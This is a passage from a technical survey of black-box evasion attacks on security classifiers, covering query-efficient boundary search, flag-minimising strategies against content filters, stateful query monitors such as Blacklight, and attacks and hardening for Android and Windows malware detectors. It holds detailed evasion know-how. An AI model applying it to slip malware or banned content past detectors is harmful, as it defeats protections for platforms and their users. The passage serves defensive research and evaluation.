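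$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i.$$

This sum gives positive weight to patterns that raised the score and negative weight to those that lowered it, so $\hat g$ points roughly toward higher suspicion scores. The attacker moves the opposite way. The estimate is crude when $n$ is small, but she can correct her direction at the next step.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues built on this kind of estimate in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), which set out three restricted settings that later work took as a starting point. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees scores but can send only a fixed number of inputs. In the partial-information setting, she sees scores only for the few labels that the model considers most likely. In the label-only setting, she sees no scores, so she builds a substitute for them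 by sending many randomly altered copies of an input and counting how often the label she wants comes back. This takes many queries, and newer label-only attacks work differently.

### Searching with labels only

An attacker who sees only labels can still measure how far away the boundary is, although she cannot see slopes. She chooses a direction, which is a fixed pattern of changes, and moves the harmful input along it until the classifier passes it. Then she locates the boundary by repeated halving, as in Lowd and Meek's method. The distance to the boundary is how much she would have to alter the input in that direction. She spends the rest of the attack searching for a direction with a shorter distance.

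Attacks differ mainly in how they improve the direction. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) breaks several of them into their parts. OPT, an early attack, measures the full distance along many slightly different directions and calculates from these how the distance changes with direction. HopSkipJump uses only one query for each nearby point, to learn whether it is on the passing side. This gives less information per point but needs far fewer queries overall. RayS considers only directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It reverses the sign of the change in one rectangular block of the image, checks with a single query whether the new pattern passes at the current distance, and measures the new distance only if it does.

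The first label-only attack on neural networks, the Boundary Attack, needed over 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably. Its successors reduced that number by a factor of between 10 and 1,000, according to Debenedetti and colleagues.

### Copying the model

An attacker can also send the target a set of inputs, record the verdicts, and train her own model, called a surrogate, on the results. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, which then alters each input slightly in the direction that most increases the surrogate's error, queries the target with the altered inputs, and trains the surrogate again. This concentrates the new queries where the surrogate is likely to be wrong.

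A surrogate trained entirely on other data requires no queries to the target before the final attempt, but attacks prepared on it fail more often. Training on the target's verdicts should make the surrogate match the target more closely, but the attacker then needs labelled examples of both classes, and each harmful example that the target detects is a flagged query. Debenedetti and colleagues point out this drawback but do not measure it. An attacker can also use a surrogate to choose promising directions, then refine them with label-only queries.

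### What a flagged query costs

For years researchers ranked attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for a security classifier. A thousand harmless photographs uploaded to a social network attract little attention, while a few that the filter labels as pornography can cost the sender the account. They propose the formula

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

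where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number that the classifier labels harmful, $c_0$ is the base cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the penalty for a flag.

The experiments tested existing attacks against an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. ImageNet has no harmful class, so each image's original label served as the one that raises a flag. The last column of the table applies illustrative prices of $0.001 per query and $1 per flag.

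| Attack | Limit on the alteration | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Straight-line distance of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 | $4,985 |
| Boundary Attack | Straight-line distance of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 | $3,848 |
| Sign-OPT | Straight-line distance of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 | $1,531 |
| HopSkipJump | Straight-line distance of 10 | 1,752 | 953 | $955 |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel value | 3,591 | 1,789 | $1,793 |
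| RayS | 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel value | 328 | 244 | $244 |

The last two rows are comparable because both attacks reached the same distortion. At the base price alone, HopSkipJump would cost $3.59 and RayS 33 cents. When each flag costs a dollar, flags make up more than 99% of the total cost of each attack. RayS has 74% of its queries flagged, against 50% for HopSkipJump, but it is still cheaper because it sends far fewer queries.

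The formula leaves out the attacker's own working time and assigns every flag the same cost, whereas real penalties tend to increase in steps. Debenedetti and colleagues cite Meta's published rules, under which an account loses the right to post for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, so the seventh flag hurts an attacker far more than the sixth. From these rules and the posting limits of Facebook and Twitter (now X), they estimate that a flag costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query. This is an informed guess, since the platforms publish little about how their filters work.

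### Buying silence with harmless-looking queries

An attacker limited mainly by flags should redesign the search to avoid them. Debenedetti and colleagues start from a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which a dropped egg survives, given a limited supply of eggs. Someone with one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. An attacker who can risk only one flag can find the classifier's boundary the same way, starting from an input that passes and moving toward the harmful one in small steps until the classifier flags it. An attacker who can risk two flags can take large steps until the first flag, return to the last input that passed, and continue in small steps.

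The table compares these methods for an interval divided into 10,000 steps, at the same illustrative prices.

| Method | Queries, at most | Flagged queries | Cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the interval | 14 | About 7 | About $7 |
| Small steps only | 10,000 | 1 | $11.00 |
| Large steps, then small ones | 200 | 2 | $2.20 |

At these prices, going from seven flags to one costs more in extra queries than it saves in flags. Going down to two flags is much cheaper.

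Debenedetti and colleagues added these searches to the existing attacks and reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The number of extra unflagged queries this required varied enormously. The costs below are based on their ImageNet results and the same prices.

| Attack and search | Flagged queries divided by | Unflagged queries multiplied by | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
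| RayS, small steps, stopping early | 2.37 | 3.42 | $244 | $103 |
| RayS, two step sizes, stopping early | 1.77 | 0.92 | $244 | $138 |
| OPT, small steps | 7.25 | 352 | $4,985 | About $2,360 |
| OPT, two step sizes | 4.09 | 4.62 | $4,985 | About $1,240 |
| HopSkipJump with OPT's slope estimate | 1.56 | 1,419 | $955 | About $1,750 |

RayS benefits because it doesn't need exact distances. The modified version stops a search as soon as the new direction is clearly better than the old one, often before it has caused any flags. With two step sizes, it also sends fewer unflagged queries than the original. HopSkipJump is harder to improve. Over 90% of its queries test single points near the boundary. The classifier flags about half of these points, and the attacker cannot tell beforehand which ones. To avoid those flags, the attacker must replace the single points with full distance measurements,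 which require more than a million unflagged queries per image. This is worthwhile only if a flag is more than about 3,300 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query.

They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, which rated each picture from 1 to 5. They counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. The original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the modified version needed 311, with 79 flagged. If each account were banned after seven flags, the attacker would need 25 accounts with the original and 12 with the modified version. This test is closer to practice than the ImageNet runs, but the service imposed no penalty for flags, so the account numbers are calculations. The alterations were noticeable and four times as large as in the ImageNet comparison. One likely reason is that the service accepted only ordinary image files, in which pixel values can change only in steps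 of 1/255.

### Query monitoring

The low-flag searches produce long, conspicuous runs of nearly identical inputs. Query monitoring, which the literature calls a stateful defence, checks for such runs whether or not the classifier flagged the individual queries. The operator stores a record of each past input, compares every new one with the records, and acts on close matches. Debenedetti and colleagues did not include this kind of detection in their formula for rating attacks, so an attack that rates well could fail quickly against a monitor.

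Comparing whole images is too slow. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, report that checking one ImageNet picture against a million stored ones took 23 minutes. Their monitor, also named Blacklight, stores a short fingerprint instead. It computes the fingerprint in four steps:

1. Round every pixel value to a coarse scale, in steps of 50 on the range from 0 to 255, so that most tiny alterations disappear.
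2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for larger images). A picture with 3,072 values has 3,053 such runs.
3. Apply a one-way hash function to each run, together with a secret random value. The result is a number from which an attacker cannot work back to the run.
4. Sort the 3,053 hashes by size and keep the top 50.

The sorting step always selects the same 50 hashes for a given picture, but nobody without the secret value can predict which runs they come from. If an attacker changes one of the picture's values enough to alter its rounded value, at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes change, and on average fewer than one of those is among the 50 in the fingerprint. Blacklight reports an attack when a new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, and searching 100,000 of them takes a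 few milliseconds.

Once the monitor finds a match, the operator can ban the account or reject the query. A ban seriously harms an innocent user whose query matched by accident, and an attacker can continue from another account. Rejection withholds only a single verdict, so it does less harm to an innocent user, but it stops an attacker only if the monitor catches nearly all of her queries. Li, Shan and colleagues also considered returning false verdicts, but set the idea aside because the operator would have to craft them carefully and keep track of what each attacker had been told.

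### Separate histories or a common one

A monitor can keep a separate query history for each account or one history for all accounts. With separate histories, an attacker can spread her queries over enough accounts that no account sends two similar inputs. A shared history prevents this, but the monitor has to store and search far more records. It can also mistake two unrelated customers for one person probing the filter if they upload the same popular picture or forward the same newsletter.

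An earlier monitor by Chen, Carlini and Wagner cleared its history after each detection, on the assumption that banning the account ended the attack. In a comparison by Li, Shan and colleagues on small photographs, this monitor detected every attack, after 52 to 54 queries on average. But it flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, and attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight keeps a common history across accounts and rejects queries instead of banning accounts, and no attack against it succeeded within 100,000 queries.

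Even a shared query history must eventually be deleted, because storage is finite. Blacklight can delete its records once a day, which lets a patient attacker stop at each rejection and resume after the next deletion. In simulations, the fastest attack needed an average of 1,092 deletions, or about three years, to succeed this way. Retraining the classifier in the meantime would presumably make some of the attacker's measurements obsolete.

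Monitoring also makes a model harder to copy, because the queries used to refine a copy tend to resemble each other too. Hooda and colleagues cite a monitor called SEAT that forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. An attacker who can buy ready-made accounts might still accept this to get a copy she can query without limit.

### Judging sequences instead of pairs

Blacklight compares a new query with one stored query at a time. If an attacker makes her queries just different enough, no pair crosses the similarity threshold, although the series as a whole still looks odd. In *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the monitor therefore links each query to its closest predecessor and adds up the similarities along the resulting chain or tree.

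Suppose an attacker sends 40 queries, and each after the first resembles an earlier one by only 30%. A threshold of 50% would miss all of them, but the 39 links add up to 11.7. In a sample that Li, Zhang and colleagues examined, 84% of harmless queries had no link. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals, and a small neural network then examines the shape of each group, because attacks tend to produce clusters of test points with steps between them. The network needs groups of at least about 15 queries, so this monitor reacts later than Blacklight.

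Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, also look at sequences, but they add the classifier's scores. Their monitor groups similar queries, using a rounding method with secret randomness, then checks whether the scores in each group depend on earlier ones. Successive pictures from a security camera resemble each other, but their scores vary without a pattern, whereas an attacker's scores drift toward the boundary because she chooses each query based on the last answer. The operator can run this check even if users see only labels, because the classifier computes the scores anyway.

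The next table brings the results together. The detection rate is the share of attack queries that the monitor caught.

| Experiment | Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Shan and colleagues, five attacks, four image collections | Blacklight | 62–100% | Under 0.1% | 2–48 |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues, six attacks, four image collections | Blacklight | 71% | 0.77% | 5 |
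| Li, Zhang and colleagues, same test | Query provenance analysis | 96% | 0.04% | 20 |
| Lee and colleagues, five attacks, small images | Similarity plus scores | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Lee and colleagues, five attacks, ImageNet | Similarity plus scores | 100% | 6% | 45 |

Blacklight's results depend heavily on the attack. Its inventors found that it caught 95% of the Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet, but Li, Zhang and colleagues measured 3% for an attack of the same name, also on ImageNet. One difference is that the first test required a particular wrong label, while the second accepted any wrong label, which changes where the search begins and how far it has to go. A monitor's average detection rate over several attacks is little help in predicting how well it will detect an attacker who can choose the attack it catches least often.

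The 6% false-positive rate in the last row is ambiguous because Lee and colleagues define the rate in one place as the share of harmless queries that the monitor reports, and in another as the share of its reports that are wrong. If a service receives 990,000 harmless queries and 10,000 attack queries, and the monitor catches all the attack queries, 6% means 59,400 false reports under the first definition and about 640 under the second. The 6% is an average over five attacks, and the highest rate was 9%. Either way, the rate was lower than the 42% they measured for Blacklight with its standard settings.

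Detection after 20 queries is early for an attack that needs thousands, but some attacks on malware detectors need only about 20 in total. Attackers who adapt to a monitor's reactions have also defeated fixed similarity thresholds. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, these attackers succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, a similar monitor, but 4% against query provenance analysis.

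### Catching more attacks means more false alarms

An operator who lowers the similarity threshold will catch more attacks and also report more innocent users. Hooda and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of monitors. They begin with a simple one that rounds each feature to the nearest whole number and reports a query if an earlier query rounded to the same numbers. Harmless inputs lie near different whole numbers, and a false positive occurs when one of them strays into a neighbour's range. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to each feature. If $D$ is the detection rate, $F$ the false-positive rate and $d$ the number of features, then

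$$D \le 1-\bigl(2-2\Phi(0.5/\beta)\bigr)^d\,(1-F),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the standard normal distribution below $z$.

With one feature, a noise level of 0.25 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate can't exceed about 95%. At a noise level of 1, the ceiling drops to 39%, and allowing a false-positive rate of 10% raises it only to 44%. For 100 features, the formula gives a ceiling too close to 100% to rule anything out, so this version mainly illustrates the mechanism.

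Their general theorem covers any monitor that extracts features in such a way that similar inputs stay similar and different ones stay different. Let $M$ be the average distance between two harmless inputs, and let $K_U$ and $K_L$ be the largest and smallest factors by which the extraction can stretch a distance. The theorem then amounts to

$$D \le \Pr\left[\lVert z\rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-F}\right],$$

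where $z$ is a list of $d$ independent standard normal numbers and $\lVert z\rVert$ is its length, typically about $\sqrt d$. The ceiling falls well below 100% only when the attacker's noise, whose length is about $\beta\sqrt d$, is at least as large as the distance between two unrelated harmless inputs. Photographs of different things are much further apart than that. The theorem is a greater worry where harmless inputs resemble each other, which makes $M$ small.

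In experiments with up to a million images per collection, Hooda and colleagues found that this trade-off held for Blacklight and PIHA at noise levels far below the theorem's limit. At every level, catching more attack queries meant accepting more false positives, and more noise made the trade-off worse. But the noise that helps an attacker avoid detection also makes her attack less effective. A slope measured over a wide area is a poor guide to the slope at her own input, and directions derived from noisier queries raised the classifier's error less.

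Ordinary users sometimes send very similar inputs, and monitors differ widely in how often they flag these as attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues fed frames from 100 randomly chosen YouTube videos to three monitors, treating each frame as a separate query. Blacklight flagged 32% of these harmless frames, PIHA 24% and query provenance analysis 0.23%. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 sequences of successive camera pictures from each collection. Blacklight flagged all 100 with its settings for small images and 96 with its settings for ImageNet, while their own monitor flagged none. They could retune Blacklight to flag none, but it then missed about half of the attack sequences.

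Email has many harmless inputs that closely resemble one another. A shop sends thousands of customers the same receipt with only the name and amount changed, and a software firm submits new builds of a program that are almost identical to the last. A similarity threshold would report these senders constantly. Checking for drift in the scores might spare the shop, because it does not write each receipt in response to the filter's last verdict. The software firm might still be reported if it had repeatedly edited its program to stop a false alarm, because its queries would then follow the same pattern as an attacker's. All these tests used images, so the monitors' performance on a mail stream is still unknown. Li, Shan and colleagues note that programmers used the underlying fingerprints on text, spam and malware before anyone applied them to images, which suggests that at least the matching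 step would carry over.

### Rate limits, coarse outputs and delayed verdicts

An operator can also restrict what each query yields, without trying to recognise attackers. A rate limit works best against attacks that replace flagged queries with huge numbers of unflagged ones. OPT with small steps needs about 1.7 million queries per image, which would take one account almost two years at the 2,400 posts a day that Twitter allowed in 2023. The version with two step sizes would take ten days. The original RayS needs no more queries than the limit allows in a single morning, so only a limit on flagged queries would slow it down. With a limit of seven flags per account, its 244 flags would use up 35 accounts. Both limits apply per account, so their value depends on how hard it is to open or buy another one.

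Coarse outputs prevent the attacker from seeing progress before the verdict flips. Lee and colleagues remark that a defender can easily frustrate score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise to them. The Blacklight experiments give an idea of the gain, because they ran the attack by Ilyas and colleagues both with scores and with labels only. On small photographs, the median attack took 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 with labels only. On ImageNet, it took 10,213 with scores, and fewer than half of the label-only runs finished within 100,000 queries. But HopSkipJump, which never uses scores, had medians of 957 and 12,625 on the same two collections. It measures alterations differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that better label-only methods have recovered much of the efficiency attackers lost when scores were hidden. Hiding scores also hurts honest customers,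 such as an analyst who uses them to decide which alarms to read first.

Delaying verdicts slows an attacker, because each step of a search depends on the previous answer. None of these experiments tested delays, but the effect follows from how the attacks work. If every verdict took a day, 328 queries sent one after another would take most of a year. The attacker could save time by sending many queries at once. To locate a boundary among 1,000 positions, she could submit all of them on one day instead of halving the interval on ten successive days, but the classifier would then flag every position on the harmful side, perhaps several hundred. Delays would slow the search by Nelson and colleagues less, because it sends all the messages of a round together. The five rounds in the earlier example would take only five days.

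Delaying feedback to an attacker is hard when the filter has to act immediately. A mail provider that held every message for a day would lose its customers, and one that delivered first and removed spam later would give recipients time to open it. The provider can more easily delay the penalty, for example by suspending accounts in weekly batches, so that a sender can't tell which message was responsible. This hides little from an attacker who has a mailbox behind the filter and can see which messages arrive.

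## Laboratory experiments on malware detectors and on hardening them

Success rates from image research can overstate the danger to a malware detector. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested two kinds of attack on a detector that converts Windows files to images and classifies them. An attack from image research, which changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, got past the detector every time, but an attack that edits the file while keeping the program working succeeded only 13% of the time.

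Part of this gap exists because the first attacker could read the model, while the second saw only its scores. But the first attacker could also change nearly every pixel, which means changing bytes all over the file, and hardly any file changed that way would run. The 100% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from real malware.

### From a list of features back to a working program

Many Android detectors describe an app by thousands of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. An attacker can change these features only by changing the app itself. Changing "can send text messages" from yes to no may remove the code that earns her money. Changing a no to a yes is easier, but she has to add real code, which can switch on other features too. Many programs can share the same set of feature values, and some sets match no program, so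 she can't compute a set that passes the detector and then work backwards to an app. Researchers call this the inverse mapping problem.

Problem-space attacks alter the program itself. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, adopt four conditions for a valid one, which Pierazzi and colleagues formulated in 2020:

1. Available transformations: the attacker makes only changes that she could make in practice.
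2. Preserved behaviour: the altered program still does its harmful work.
3. Plausibility: the program looks realistic to an analyst who inspects it.
4. Survival of preprocessing: the changes are still there after the defender's software has prepared the file. If that software strips out code that can never run, adding such code achieves nothing.

An attacker who alters malware to evade a detector does not have to keep the change small. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that a doctored bank logo in a spam message must still look right to the recipient, whereas nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program. The attacker can add as much as she likes, but removing things is harder. Off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a Windows file automatically, while removing an imported function requires the source code, which a criminal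 who rents malware from its developer may not have.

### How REPLICANT works

REPLICANT is a program that learns to evade Android malware detectors while seeing only the labels they return. It uses code fragments that researchers extracted from harmless apps. Each fragment is self-contained, so an attacker can insert it into a malicious app without disturbing the rest of the code. She also knows in advance which features it will switch on.

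McFadden and colleagues trained REPLICANT by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. At each step, it takes the malicious app's current feature list and chooses whether to submit the app to the detector or modify it further. If it modifies the app, a second part of the policy picks the fragment to insert. Evading the detector earns 100 points, while each flagged query and each inserted fragment subtracts one. REPLICANT therefore learns which fragments help and how much to change the app before risking a query.

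The attacker trains the policy entirely on a surrogate, then uses it against the real target. If the target flags a modified app, the attacker uses the policy to modify it further and submits it again. Most earlier attacks on Android detectors run a new search for each app, guided by the detector's score. In this comparison, they had to use the surrogate's score instead.

The tests covered seven detectors, from a linear model to neural networks, and three feature sets of 379 to 11,912 features. The training data came from 2021 or 2022. Surrogate and target could each be any combination of these, which gives 7 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 1,764 settings. Across all of them, REPLICANT evaded detection for 78.8% of the malware within twenty queries, compared with 65.2% for APG, the best earlier attack.

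| Difference between surrogate and target | Evasion within 20 queries | Average queries per app | Evasion by versions prepared on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples only | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Training year | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Type of detector | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| Feature set | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| All three | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| Average of all settings | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

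The table suggests how much secrecy helps defenders. Keeping the training data private hardly hindered REPLICANT. An attacker who also guessed wrong about the type of detector and its features still succeeded almost three times in four, but needed more than twice as many queries. Simple transfer without feedback from the target, shown in the last column, worked far less often, and its success rate also fell as the surrogate became less like the target.

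McFadden and colleagues also ran a version that chose its fragments and submission times at random, and it evaded detection for 59.4% of the malware. Learning added about 19 percentage points. Most of the threat therefore came from the fragments themselves, because the detectors treat harmless code as evidence that a program is benign. Results differed widely between detectors. With a surrogate of the same type, random insertions got past the DRMD detector only 17% of the time, while REPLICANT got past it 90% of the time, so testing DRMD only with random insertions would have made it look fairly safe.

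### What the experiment controlled for and left out

An attack can seem better than others merely because it has better modifications to choose from, so McFadden and colleagues gave all the attacks the same access and, with one exception, the same stock of fragments. The exception could not handle the full stock, so they built a smaller set of 662 modifications for it. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. For the main tests, they used malware from the year after the target's training data, since detectors in use also face malware newer than their training data. They attacked only apps that every detector caught in unaltered form, so differences in evasion rates could not come from some detectors missing more of the unaltered malware.

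The threshold for labeling an app as malware mattered more. In the main tests, an app counted as malware if at least two antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a scanning service, flagged it. When McFadden and colleagues raised the threshold to four, REPLICANT's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They attribute this partly to cleaner training data, which gave the attacker better surrogates.

The researchers calculated the effect of each insertion from the known features of the fragments, rather than building and running every altered app. The claim that the altered apps would still work depends on how the fragments were cut and on rules that stopped REPLICANT from combining fragments with conflicting code.

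All seven detectors examine an app without running it. Commercial antivirus products also compare files with databases of known malware, and some run suspicious programs in a sandbox, a closed environment for observing behaviour. Inserting harmless code leaves the harmful behaviour in place, so a sandbox could still catch the app. Gimenez and colleagues note that malware can evade detection by checking whether it is in a sandbox and avoiding harmful behaviour there, but these experiments did not test that attack.

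The target detectors also answered every query without penalty. An attack ends with the first version that passes, so every earlier query was flagged, about 6.6 of the average 7.4 queries per app. At the illustrative price of a dollar per flag, an attack would cost less than $7 per app, compared with $244 for the cheapest attack on ImageNet photographs, although the attacker must also pay to build the surrogate. Most of these attacks would also succeed before query provenance analysis could detect them, since it needed about 20 queries in the image tests.

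Even without any attack, detectors trained on data from 2021 missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022 and 95% of the malware from 2024. The 78.8% figure applies only to the malware that the detectors could still recognise.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most common way to harden a detector. The engineer attacks her own detector, adds the successful versions to the training data with the label "harmful", and trains again. In mathematical form, the goal is

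$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)} L\bigl(f_\phi(x'),\,y\bigr)\right].$$

Here $f_\phi$ is the detector with adjustable weights $\phi$, $x$ is a training example with correct label $y$, $L$ is the penalty for a wrong or doubtful verdict, and $\Delta(x)$ contains every altered version of $x$ that the attacker could make. The inner maximum is the largest penalty among those versions. The outer minimum means that training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of these largest penalties. If a malicious app has three possible altered versions, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 2, the engineer trains the detector on the version with a penalty of 2.

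For photographs, $\Delta(x)$ is usually a narrow range around each pixel value, and the engineer can search it by following the slope of the penalty. For apps, $\Delta(x)$ contains every working combination of insertions, which is far too many to try. She has to rely on an attack program to find combinations that evade the detector, so the detector isn't trained on the kinds of evasion that the program misses.

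McFadden and colleagues hardened each of the seven detectors in 15 rounds. In every round, they trained a new version of REPLICANT that had access to the detector's scores and could query it without limit, then retrained the detector on all the evasive apps REPLICANT had produced while learning. After the hardening, this attack, which they call white-box, succeeded for an average of 9.9% of the malware across the seven detectors. APG, an attack they had not used in the hardening, succeeded for an average of 16.3%, but it still evaded the hardened version of one detector, HCC, 51.2% of the time.

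Hardening with APG worked much less well. Afterward, REPLICANT could still get 62.4% of the malware past the detectors, and APG could get 35.6% past them. At each step, APG inserts the fragment that lowers the score most, so it keeps producing similar apps. McFadden and colleagues think hardening with REPLICANT works better because REPLICANT tries many different combinations while it is still learning, and the detector trains on all of them.

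Hardening with REPLICANT made detectors somewhat less accurate on unaltered apps. In the first month after training, their average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 74.8%, compared with 80.4% without hardening. For one linear detector, SecSVM, hardening lowered the score from 78.7% to 60.8%, which few operators would accept.

The protection also depended heavily on which fragments the defender had used. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with only half of the stock. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. They then gave her the other half in stages, and with the full stock she succeeded 91.3% of the time. The additional fragments were just code from harmless apps that the defender had not used, so she needed no new technique. Real attackers can take fragments from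 any app, so an operator should treat a figure such as 9.9% as temporary.

Adversarial training is also slow. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, estimate that it takes 8 to 12 times as long as ordinary training. This slows each retraining, but not the finished detector's checks on files. They propose a defence that needs less computation. It rounds the features more coarsely and consults a second model when the first has low confidence. In their tests, attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time against this defence and 28.6% of the time against adversarial training. These attacks changed lists of features rather than programs, so the results are weak evidence about working malware.

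### Retraining as malware changes

Both malware and harmless software change over time, which researchers call drift. Operators respond by retraining their detectors. In active learning, a common method, analysts label the new samples the detector is least certain about. McFadden and colleagues compared five ways of maintaining a detector from 2022 to 2024, with 400 samples labeled a month for active learning.

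| Maintenance | F1 score over the period | Success of the white-box attacker | Success of the label-only attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening once | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, then monthly retraining | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly retraining and renewed hardening | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary retraining kept the detectors more accurate but hardly affected the attackers. It also undid part of the earlier hardening, because the new training data contained no altered apps. Running one round of attacks on each month's new malware and adding the resulting apps to the training data solved this problem with almost no loss of accuracy.

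The attackers in this comparison learned their policies once and never updated them, so the low success rates are optimistic. Attacks on a detector hardened once succeeded 0.1% of the time here, but 9.9% of the time in the earlier experiment, where the attacker practised on the hardened detector. An attacker who retrained her policy every month would probably succeed more than 0.6% of the time against the last method. Even the best F1 score was only about 50%, so the hardened detectors still made many mistakes on unaltered apps.

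### Hardening a Windows detector

Li, Akil and Bertino studied a detector designed to handle drift. Each month, its training combines older labelled files with 500 newly labelled ones and aims to make the model represent both groups in the same way. The model then has to classify the following month's malware. MalGuise, the attack on working files, redirects some of a program's function calls through added code that has no other effect. It needs more access than REPLICANT because it uses the detector's score to choose which calls to redirect.

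The next table shows four versions of the detector. The image-style attack shifts every pixel by up to 2/255. The training times are averages per monthly update and include the time taken to produce the altered files.

| Altered examples in training | Success of image-style attack | Success of MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
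| Pictures, from old and new files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Working programs, from new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| Working programs, from old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Training on altered pictures gave no protection against working malware, and vice versa. A vendor who reports robustness against image-style attacks has therefore shown little about its protection against the attacks its customers will face. The option in the third row is the best choice against MalGuise. Altering the old files as well reduced MalGuise's success by less than two points, but the detector then missed more than half of the malware it had caught before.

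The gain from hardening with MalGuise files looks smaller than in the Android results because MalGuise evaded this detector only 12.9% of the time before hardening. Against a detector that reads raw bytes, it had succeeded more than 90% of the time. Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that the picture-based model barely reacts to a few local changes in the file. Their samples were also fairly small, between 54 and 541 files per test, because they attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector in the study caught. The 12.9% rate varied by about nine points from month to month.

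One proposed defense runs two models side by side, each hardened against a different kind of attack, and blocks a file if either model flags it. The researchers who proposed it have not tested it. If each model wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, the pair could wrongly flag up to 2%.

### Monotone classifiers

Adversarial training failed when the attacker inserted fragments that the defender had not used in training. A monotone classifier avoids this problem because added features can never lower its harm score, so no attack that only adds content can succeed.

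A linear detector might use three features and a threshold of 4. It would add 3 points if an app sends text messages, add 2 if the app downloads code after installation, and subtract 2 if the app contains a well-known photo-editing library. A monotone version can't subtract points, so it would give the library 0.

| App | Sends texts | Downloads code | Photo library | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
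|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious app | Yes | Yes | No | 5 | 5 |
| Malicious app with the library inserted | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| Honest photo editor | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 5 |

The ordinary detector blocks the malicious app until the attacker inserts the library. The monotone detector blocks it either way, but it also blocks the honest photo editor. Both detectors receive identical descriptions of the photo editor and the malicious app with the library inserted, so they must treat the two alike, and the operator has to choose between missing the malware and blocking the honest app. The ordinary detector makes fewer mistakes if attackers rarely insert the library, but the monotone detector is better if they do so routinely.

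The guarantee needs monotone features as well as a monotone classifier. Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector resists a set of modifications if they can only raise its features and if raising a feature can never lower the score. Many common features fail the first condition. Suppose a suspicious byte value makes up 10% of a 1,000-byte file. If the attacker appends 1,000 other bytes, that value's share falls to 5%, which can lower the score.

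They compared monotone and ordinary detectors on two sets of Windows features. One was EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. The other was a set of 40 features they picked by hand because an attacker without the source code can hardly reduce their values. Accuracy in the table is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of malware for which all eight attacks failed.

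| Detector | Features | AUC | Malware that no attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
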